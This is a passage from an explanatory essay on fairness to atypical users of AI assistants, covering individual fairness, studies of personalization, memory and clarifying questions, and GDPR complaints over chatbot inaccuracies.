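Psychiatric patients are an obvious gap in the evidence, given how serious the argument about them is, and so are people with intellectual disabilities. Wohn's autistic interviewees could all manage an hour or more on Zoom, and autistic people who can't may want quite different things from an assistant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked questions only in English, and Groschupp and colleagues recruited only English-speaking participants in two rich countries. Someone who uses an assistant in Quechua or Somali could face several of these problems at once.

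People who are atypical in more than one way have also received little attention. Compared with no user description, Claude scored about four points lower for an American with little schooling and less than one point lower for an educated Iranian, but 26 points lower for an Iranian with little schooling. Adding up the separate results for each trait would have missed most of that drop.

People like the woman in Hamburg, whose unusual wish has nothing to do with any group, appear in the research mainly as simulated travellers and, in the access-control study, as anonymous low scores. Studies that recruit current users leave out people who gave up on assistants because the answers never suited them, though these people may have had the worst experiences.

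No published study appears to measure these harms across all of an assistant's users. Such a study would need a random sample that included people who had stopped using the assistant, and it would have to record what each person wanted, what the assistant gave them and any harm the difference caused. Groschupp and colleagues come closest by reporting a score for every participant, but they cover only one kind of decision, and their participants were paid volunteers on a research website. Companies have records of far more conversations, but these don't show which missing suggestion the user would have preferred.

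Nobody can say whether assistants harm autistic users more than people who write in a second language, because the evidence covers different harms for each group. For autistic users it consists of declined invitations, and for second-language writers it consists largely of wrong exam answers and weaker letters.

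## When is the pattern unfair?

An assistant's mistake can be harmful without being unfair. Fairness depends partly on how mistakes are spread across users, as a few invented numbers can show.

Suppose an assistant serves 100 women and 100 men. In each group, 90 users are typical and always get a good answer, and 10 are atypical and always get a bad one. The assistant is 90% accurate for both groups, so comparing their accuracy shows no disparity, even though the assistant fails every atypical user.

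If 30 of the women are atypical instead of 10, accuracy for women falls to 70% and a gap of 20 percentage points appears, even though the assistant treats each atypical user exactly as before. The gap is a useful warning, but it points to women in general, although 70 of them have no problem, and it draws attention away from the 10 atypical men. A developer could close the gap by fixing the answers for 20 of the atypical women. Both groups would then have 90% accuracy, but the other 10 atypical women and the 10 atypical men would still get only bad answers.

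An average failure rate also doesn't show whether the same people get bad answers repeatedly. Suppose 100 people in a single group make 50 requests each, and an assistant fails on 500 of their 5,000 requests. If the failures are random, roughly 97 of the 100 people will get between one and nine bad answers. If the failures come from wrong assumptions that last, ten people may get 50 bad answers each while the other 90 get none. An audit that checks one answer per person will find about ten failures in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

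### Group fairness and individual fairness

Tests of *group fairness* compare groups, such as women and men, while tests of *individual fairness* compare one person with another. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines both for systems that sort people, such as an advertising network that decides which credit card to show someone.

Their version of group fairness is *statistical parity*, which requires each outcome to be about equally common in both groups. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In symbols, M(x) stands for the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, and d(x, y) for how much x and y differ in ways that matter for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

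D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. If the only outcomes are a good answer and a bad one, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a bad one. When two users differ by 0.1 and one has a 5% chance of a bad answer, the other's chance can't be higher than 15%.

Anyone applying this formula to an assistant must first decide what counts as an outcome and what makes two users similar. If the outcome is the answer itself, an assistant that recommends the direct train to everybody counts as fair, because, as Dwork and colleagues note, a system can always satisfy the rule by treating everyone identically. The outcome should therefore be whether the answer fits what the user wants.

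The choice of similarity measure matters just as much, because a measure that treats an unusual wish as a large difference would permit almost any difference in service. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organization might propose one, and that it would be open to public debate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists the need to define similarity among the approach's weaknesses. For users who have given a contrary signal, a sensible measure is how clearly they have said what they want. Two people who state feasible wishes equally clearly then have a distance of zero and should have the same chance of a fitting answer.

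The table applies these choices to the four examples, assuming that all the users were equally clear.

| Example | Gap between groups | Each person's chance of a bad answer | Individually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 atypical users in each group | None | 0% or 100% | No |
| 30 atypical women, 10 atypical men | 20 points | 0% or 100% | No |
| One group, random failures | Nothing to compare | 10% for everyone | Yes |
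| One group, persistent failures | Nothing to compare | 0% or 100% | No |

The assistant that fails at random is fair in this sense but may still be a bad assistant, because individual fairness concerns only how the risk is distributed.

Dwork and colleagues also describe cases in which equal results for groups conceal an obvious injustice. In one, the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the majority culture the reverse is true. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent in finance may hire equal shares of both groups and still pick the wrong people from the minority, because the employer assumes that the same sign means the same thing in everyone. An assistant that assumes by default that a user is typical makes a similar error.

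Group comparisons are still necessary because the measure of similarity can be biased. For instance, if it rates people who write in a second language as less clear, the rule will allow worse answers for all of them, and comparing groups would reveal the problem.

### What OpenAI found by changing names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of fairness towards a chatbot's own users. It compared groups of users by testing six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, on 1.1 million prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had written up to January 2024. The models answered each prompt as if the user had a certain first name, such as one typical of women or of men. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats.

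GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype. The researchers didn't tell it which answer had gone to which group, because when they did, it labelled nearly every difference harmful.

Chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, so some pairs of answers to a woman and a man will match a stereotype by chance. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chooses each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give teaching projects to the woman and engineering projects to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical ones, which gives zero in this example.

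On a random sample of prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with people's on gender (correlation 0.86) but much less on Hispanic versus white names (0.34), so the results on race are less certain.

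As with other paired prompts, only the name changes, so any difference in the answers is due to the name. But the method can't detect unfairness that comes from people's writing styles or choice of topics, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

The study also replayed only the first message of each chat, since a user's later messages depend on what the assistant said, so none of its users could correct a wrong guess. If users named Mary and John both asked for the train route with the most changes and both got the direct service, the study would find no difference between them. Eloundou and colleagues make the same point with the extreme case of a chatbot that never responds and so has no name bias. Because the study treats every prompt separately, it also can't show whether the failures it finds are spread over many users or keep happening to a few.

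### What it means to treat someone as an individual

A user might object that an assistant that ignores their correction isn't treating them as an individual. Philosophers have long argued about what that complaint means, mostly when discussing *statistical discrimination*, the use of facts about a group as evidence about one of its members. Insurers do this when they charge young drivers more.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher, argued in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. He rejected the simplest view, that treating people as individuals means not generalizing about them at all, because even evidence about a single person is useful only with the help of generalizations. For example, an employer who reads a glowing reference assumes that people with glowing references tend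 to work well.

An assistant that plans a direct trip for the woman in Hamburg clearly fails this test, because her wish was relevant and she had typed it in the same conversation. The case is less clear if she stated the wish months ago and a memory program doesn't retrieve it. Whether the information was "reasonably available" then depends on how much effort we can expect from the company that built the program, and philosophers can't settle that by defining the term.

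In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) also allows generalizations but bases the requirement on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. Respecting that capacity includes giving weight to the choices a person has already made. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that even inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them. An assistant that suggests historically Black universities to a student who mentions being Black is therefore not necessarily doing anything wrong. But it would be wrong to keep suggesting them after the student had said that only the quality of the marine engineering course mattered.

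This account explains why ignoring a user's wish can be insulting even when it does little harm. The woman enjoys stations and has decided to spend her trip in them, but the assistant plans as if a 74-year-old couldn't be serious about that. The account fits Jess Smith's case less well, because she did not choose to have one arm. On this view, the wrong lies in overriding her choice about how ChatGPT should portray her.

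It is also debatable whether software can disrespect anyone. The complaint makes more sense against the company that decides how the assistant should treat corrections and how much to test it before release.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, focus on how much care the decision-maker took rather than on attitudes. They write about loans, bail and hiring, where a statistical rule may work well on average and still be wrong for a particular person. In their view, a decision-maker shouldn't assume that the rule fits the person, and the more harm a decision could do, the more care they should take to rule out an exception. That means considering how much information about the person the rule uses and how uncertain its prediction remains.

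A decision can violate this right even if it turns out to be correct. If a judge set sentences by tossing a coin, some would be appropriate by luck, but no defendant would have received proper consideration. Not every mistake violates the right, since even a careful decision can be wrong.

Cen and Raghavan require only "cursory consideration" for decisions that risk very little harm. A single train plan is surely such a decision, so of the three accounts, theirs is the most lenient towards an assistant that gets one wrong. But even cursory consideration should include reading the user's message. They observe that a judge can take in an unexpected fact, such as a defendant's voluntary work, but most data-driven rules can't because their inputs are fixed. A chatbot can read whatever the user types, so its developer can't use fixed inputs as an excuse.

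Repetition also makes a wrong assumption more harmful. Cen and Raghavan point out that if a popular hiring program underrates an applicant, it may do so at every employer that uses it, while human employers make different mistakes. Similarly, an assistant that reads the same wrong note about a user before every conversation may make the same mistake each time.

Their argument is less helpful when both possible errors are harmful. They advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when they are too uncertain. If OpenAI isn't sure whether an account's owner is 17 or 37, treating the owner as an adult could harm a teenager, and treating the owner as a minor restricts an adult. The right to be an exception doesn't determine whose interests should come first.

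### How far a default is defensible

Default assumptions can be defended partly because they save most users the trouble of explaining themselves. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, also argues that statistical profiling is a universal feature of human thinking and not wrongful in itself, though a profile can be objectionable if it places unreasonable burdens on people.

Default assumptions can be fair even to the users they don't fit. Most people are atypical for some requests, and someone who asks typical questions about trains may want unusual recipes. Each person then gains from the defaults on most requests and loses on a few. Someone who didn't know which of their wishes would be unusual could reasonably accept that trade-off.

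Collecting more personal data is the obvious way to make better guesses about users, but it creates privacy risks. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warns in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that connecting an AI agent to someone's email or messages gives it unprecedented access to private information. Some of that information concerns people who wrote to the user and don't know about the agent. Several companies had planned to train models on such messages but agreed not to after the regulator objected.

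Using more details about a person doesn't guarantee better guesses. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a program that makes predictions about a patient from similar earlier patients. The more details it uses, the fewer earlier patients match, so it has less evidence. This problem is probably worst for people with unusual combinations of traits, who had few matches to begin with.

These arguments are convincing for a first guess, but they don't justify keeping it after the user has given a credible contrary signal. By then the user has volunteered the information the assistant would otherwise have to collect. The assistant still has to generalize, but it can now generalize from people who ask for the same unusual thing. The bargain also depends on everyone being the exception sometimes. The ten people with 50 failures each suffer all the harm from a default that benefits the other 90.

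Exceptions include a stated age from someone with a reason to lie, a psychiatric patient's delusion, and a wish that affects other people.

Doing what the user wants may also be expensive. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for contesting decisions, modelled on American employment law, that could help here. The person first shows that the decision-maker failed to take proper care. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would take significant resources or cause disproportionate harm to others, and the person can answer by proposing a workable alternative. In Smith's case, OpenAI could have argued that teaching its model to draw limb differences was costly. Smith could have replied that ChatGPT should at least have told her it couldn't draw her arm, instead of giving her a second one.

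An assistant's honest but wrong first guess about a user is rarely unfair. Keeping that guess despite a credible correction is unfair if the developer could have made the assistant follow the correction at reasonable cost, even if the harm is small and the user belongs to no disadvantaged group. It is more unfair if the same people have to correct the assistant repeatedly.

### What European law offers

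The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union some protection against a wrong profile. Article 5(1)(d) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people demand that an organization correct inaccurate data about them.

These rights fit user memory well. If ChatGPT had stored the note "prefers direct trains" about the woman in Hamburg, that would be information about an identifiable person, and she could ask OpenAI to correct it. She could also delete the note herself in the settings, so the legal right matters more for inferences that users can't see or edit.

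Predictions are harder to correct than facts. Suppose a company records a 70% chance that an account belongs to a minor. The owner is 40 and can prove it, but the company might argue that 70% was an accurate estimate given what it knew. Once it has the proof, it would struggle to justify keeping the old estimate.

The right to rectification does little about a typical-user default. If a model tends to suggest direct trains to everyone, OpenAI has no record about the woman to correct. Cen and Raghavan distinguish their proposed right from rectification for a related reason. A person who demands rectification has to show that something is wrong, while the proposed right would require the decision-maker to take care beforehand.

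Regulators have barely tested how the accuracy rules apply to chatbots. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that noyb, a privacy organization founded by the activist Max Schrems, had complained to Austria's regulator about false statements by ChatGPT. The chatbot kept getting a public figure's birthday wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the data and said that correcting it wasn't possible (The Star, *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, 2024).

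A more serious complaint followed in March 2025. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The crimes were invented, but the answer also included real details of his life. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a template reply, according to noyb (2025). The organization filed the case in Norway under the accuracy principle and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust its model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025, according to noyb's case record.

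*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published by the lawyers Jansen and Per Meyerdierks in October 2026, describes the case as still with the Irish regulator. They also address the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and conclude that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A note that an assistant stores about its user and later relies on would seem to fall on the factual side, even if the assistant made it up.

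No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the accuracy principle or the right to rectification to what a chatbot infers about its user. The Norwegian complaint comes closest, but it concerns ChatGPT's answer to a question about a named person, not a profile that shaped its advice to him.

Other cases have involved different rules. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. When the Cross-Border Data Forum published *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind against generative AI. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because it considered Ireland's regulator responsible for the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the alleged violations, which included problems with the legal basis for training and a lack of age checks,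 but not inaccuracy.

In November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données ordered a chatbot app to obtain explicit consent before training its models on sensitive data. According to the regulator's summary, *L'APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* (2026), sensitive data includes anything that allows inferences about a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs. The decision restricts the use of such data but doesn't address what happens when an inference is wrong. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of supervising AI in Ireland, has sections on transparency, legal basis, data minimisation and the right to object, but none on accuracy or rectification.

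A clearer test would be a complaint from someone who corrected an assistant's note, found that the assistant still acted on the old version, and then asked the company for rectification.

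## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

A privacy complaint can take years, so users also need remedies that work during a conversation. Steering and Bayesian teaching change how a model treats users in general. An assistant can reduce errors with a particular user by asking what they want, showing its assumptions, labelling its notes about them or using fewer of those notes.

### When a question is worth asking

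A clarifying question takes up the user's time even if the default would have suited them. Decision theorists weigh that time against the question's *value of information*, which is how much more the user can expect to benefit if the assistant chooses the best action after hearing the answer instead of now. The assistant should ask only if this gain outweighs the time the question takes.

Suppose an assistant would plan a direct train by default, and a question costs the user one minute and always reveals the right plan.

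| Chance that the default is wrong | Cost of a wrong plan | Expected cost of not asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 1% | 20 minutes | 12 seconds | Don't ask |
| 1% | 500 minutes (a non-refundable ticket) | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 10% | 3 minutes (easy to correct) | 18 seconds | Don't ask |

The rule can still serve atypical users badly. An assistant that estimates a 1% chance that its default is wrong, when the true chance is 10%, will not ask when it should. Even with the right estimate, the one user in 100 who wants something different gets the wrong plan in the second row, because asking all 100 users would take 100 minutes and save one person 20 minutes.

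The woman in Hamburg has already said what she wants. If her statement makes it 83% likely that she wants as many changes as possible, as in the earlier example, planning the direct train has an expected loss of about 17 minutes, compared with about three and a half for planning the changes. It could still be worth taking a minute to check that she doesn't mind arriving at midnight, but the rule doesn't justify going back to the direct train.

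The burden that questions place on users is hard to measure. *Value of Information* (2026) assigns the same penalty to every question and acknowledges that this simplifies the mental effort involved. Answering may take much longer for someone who types with difficulty or writes in a second language. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that a question also takes attention the person needs for other tasks, so it might be better for an agent to search for the missing information itself.

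Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that follows the rule. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. They tested it on cooking tasks with simulated users who had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Without examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions.

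In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, the researchers let users correct a wrong answer. Their assistant asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, as in the last row of the table, while the other methods needed more exchanges than before. Longer reasoning didn't make an ordinary model ask more. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when the researchers set its reasoning effort above "low", apparently because it used the extra effort to compose its answer.

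### Training models to ask better questions

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small Llama model to imitate a program that asks the question whose answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. With yes-or-no questions, this is usually the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

In the film test, the model asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others. On average, its recommendation was halfway down the user's ranking before training, no better than chance, and a tenth of the way down afterwards. The model picked the user's favourite 3.2% of the time before training and 34.5% afterwards, compared with 41.0% for the program it imitated.

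The model had to learn to use the answers as well as ask the questions. When the researchers trained it on just the questions and final recommendations, it found the favourite 8.5% of the time. It did much better when it also learned to write down its estimate of the user's tastes. The model trained without these estimates had gathered much of the necessary information but, like Gemma with the flights, couldn't use it to make a good recommendation.

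Models trained this way on two of the study's three tasks showed no reliable improvement on the third. The simulated users were also less varied than real ones. Each gave every film attribute a weight between 0 and 0.9, so some were indifferent to an attribute but none wanted less of it, as a traveller who prefers a slower train wants less speed.

A question also needs to have an answer that could change what the assistant does. Whether someone is travelling for work or pleasure may be impossible to predict, but asking is useless if the assistant would plan the same route either way. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* therefore rewards a model for the result of its questions. The researchers hid some details of a picture description, let a small Qwen model question a simulated user, and rewarded the model for each hidden detail it included in its final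 description. With patient users, training raised the share of hidden details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

In a later test, 76 people each tried to recreate six pictures and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. The trained assistant produced images somewhat closer to the originals than the untrained one did. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, and each round took about 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers to them were about 17 words longer. Participants could also look at the picture they were trying to recreate throughout the task, whereas people planning a trip may not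 yet know what they want.

Asking more questions brings diminishing returns. In programming tasks, *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) found that accuracy stopped improving once models could ask more than an average of one question per problem. One trained model solved more problems than the untrained version while asking fewer questions. All the trained models did worse when a problem's description had several gaps, because one question could fill only one of them. An assistant that asks only one question would presumably have the same difficulty with someone whose wishes are unusual in several ways.

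### Showing users what the assistant assumes

Clarifying questions help only if the assistant detects that it might be wrong. Even when it doesn't, it can show its assumptions and let the user object. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a display, TalkTuner, built for a Llama 2 chatbot. Linear probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat shows the most likely guess for each, with the system's confidence as a percentage. The user can set a guess to 100% or 0%, and the system then steers the activations accordingly and writes a new answer.

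The controls had strong effects. For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 could match the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. Some of the changes were harmful. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who corrects the panel to show a low income could therefore get false information.

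Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried TalkTuner on tasks such as choosing an outfit and planning a trip. After six turns, the system's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and saw on the panel that the system had classified him as a woman. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

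Participants rated their desire to see the panel 6.1 out of 7 on average, and some preferred pressing a button to typing a long description of themselves. But five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. One pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy marking their own status as low. The panel also has no control for telling the assistant that a 74-year-old likes changing trains.

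Later systems come closer to showing preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an interface that displays what a choice seems to reveal, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", and lets the person adjust the level before submitting it. The recommender system in *CLEAR* (2026) lists the user's interests in plain language, and the user's edits override its inferences. All three participants interviewed for *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) wanted a single profile that they could adjust for particular tasks. Someone could use such a profile to request a slow train on holiday but a fast one to a funeral.

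Monteiro and colleagues used a research tool to show 18 people what a model could infer from their ChatGPT histories. The tool is the nearest successor to TalkTuner for chatbot users. It links each inference to the messages behind it, so a user can see why it might be wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. The tool treated another participant's single request as a habit, and that participant wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Unlike TalkTuner, the tool generates its own inferences and doesn't show which ones ChatGPT acted on, and correcting them wouldn't change ChatGPT's answers.

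A display may also have little effect on what people do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing chatbots who could see the model's internal tendencies revised their instructions about as often as those who couldn't. TalkTuner's users may have had a stronger reason to act on what they saw, because it showed the chatbot's assumptions about them rather than the character of a chatbot they were designing.

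### Notes that record where a claim came from

An assistant that stores notes should also store the evidence for them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that memory systems distinguish raw observations, facts extracted from them, inferences and later revisions. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a design in which every stored claim must point to the passage that supports it. In the audiobook example, the note about Joanna's preference would point to the assistant's own suggestion, so the assistant could see that she had never agreed to it. A system could also label each note when it is written, using categories like those in Dash and colleagues' audit.

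The labels have to be accurate, and models are poor at judging their own inferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Zhang, Liu and August had people check facts that a Llama model extracted about users from their conversations. When the checkers were unsure about a fact, the most common reason (53.9%) was that the model generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16.1% of these cases, the model confused a task with the person, such as when it treated a fictional cover letter as a description of the user's own career.

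A small classifier trained on the checkers' judgments caught 92.6% of the doubtful facts, but about four in ten of the facts it flagged were fine. These false alarms matter less because the system sends flagged facts back to the model to revise instead of discarding them. In a trial with 250 facts, revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, most of them students, about ChatGPT's memory. Beyond accurate labels, participants wanted to know what the system had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete those inferences. One wanted to be told "what memory was replaced" after an update, and another suggested a warning icon that would ask before accepting a change. One participant had started a new conversation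 because ChatGPT kept returning to the first version of a request.

The researchers suggest holding each new note as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. But approving every note would be tiresome, and they warn that more control can mean more mental effort. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to save explicit requests without asking, and to ask only about inferences that could affect many later answers.

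Monteiro and colleagues note that the main platforms already let users read and delete stored memories. Deleting a memory may not be enough in ChatGPT, because it can also draw on past chats. ChatGPT users can avoid personalization by using a mode without memory, but atypical users then have to explain their wishes again each time.

No published test appears to show how reliably correcting the memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini changes later answers. The simulated assistants described earlier often failed to follow an instruction that replaced an older one. Researchers could test the commercial products in the same way, by correcting a note, opening a new conversation and making a request that the old note would affect. They would need to repeat this many times and compare the answers with those from an account that never had the wrong note.

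### Choosing which notes to use

A true fact about a user can still make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to the request. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* also compared how people and models choose which facts to use. Three people and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether a fact about a user should affect the answer to a request, across 3,969 pairs of facts and requests.

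Each person considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. For example, an untrained Qwen model selected a user's creativity as a fact that should affect the answer to a simple factual question, because the answer could explain the subject "in a way that connects to creative processes". The models' selections were more alike than the people's, so checking with a second model would probably not help.

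Training on the human judgments made this model much more selective. Most of the judges considered a fact relevant in 61.1% of the cases where the model chose it, up from 26.7%. But the model found only 67.4% of the relevant facts, down from 94.2%. For an atypical user, one of the facts it missed might be the unusual wish that should have changed the answer.

Even when the researchers gave the models only the facts that most judges had considered relevant, people rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that most personalized answers were worse. Other language models rated the personalized answers more highly than people did, so a developer who relied on such ratings could overestimate how well personalization worked.

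The judges were not the users themselves, and the study settled disagreements by majority vote. The study is therefore a good test of whether a model uses facts that most people would find irrelevant, but a weaker guide to serving users with unusual interests. A user who loves stations might want a city-break plan to reflect that, even if all three judges would have left it out.

### What the developers' rules say

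Developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tell models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording. When the intention is unclear, models should make a safe guess, state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

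Planning a route with one change for the woman in Hamburg would be a mistake under either document. But the documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and only tests can show how often the models do it. In the relevance study, most of the judges disagreed with about 63% of the facts Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected and 67% of those GPT-5.4 selected. This suggests that both models read more into what they know about a user than people would, though it isn't a direct test of the rules, since nobody had rejected an assumption.

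Even a model that followed its rules perfectly wouldn't correct mistakes made elsewhere in the product, such as those of ChatGPT's age prediction.

### Who does the correcting

The remedy that takes the least time overall can be the hardest on atypical users. Suppose ten of 100 travellers want something unusual. Asking everyone a one-minute question takes 100 minutes, shared equally. Acting on the default and waiting for three-minute corrections takes only 30 minutes, but all of that time comes from the ten atypical travellers. Over 20 trips, each of them loses an hour if the assistant forgets their corrections, but only three minutes if it remembers. Relying on corrections is therefore much easier to defend if the assistant remembers them.

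Remembering personal details reduces users' privacy, and this also affects some users more than others. A typical user can get a suitable answer without revealing anything, while someone with an unusual illness or family situation may have to explain it. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences about them (3.75 out of 5 on average), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside services that act for the user (2.34) doing so. Some of the Chinese interviewees left personal details out of their requests or erased them first. People can sometimes disclose less by saying what they want but not why, as when a traveller asks for a route without stairs and doesn't mention a diagnosis.

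An assistant that believes everything it reads will make different mistakes. Users know best what they want, but they can be wrong about when the last train leaves, so the assistant should check the timetable even if they sound certain. Pasted text may describe someone else, so the assistant shouldn't assume that a pasted job description is the user's own.

A sincere wish may also be temporary. Someone who asks an AI companion for an iced drink one day hasn't necessarily given up warm ones. An assistant can follow the request immediately but wait for more evidence, or ask the user, before changing its notes about them.
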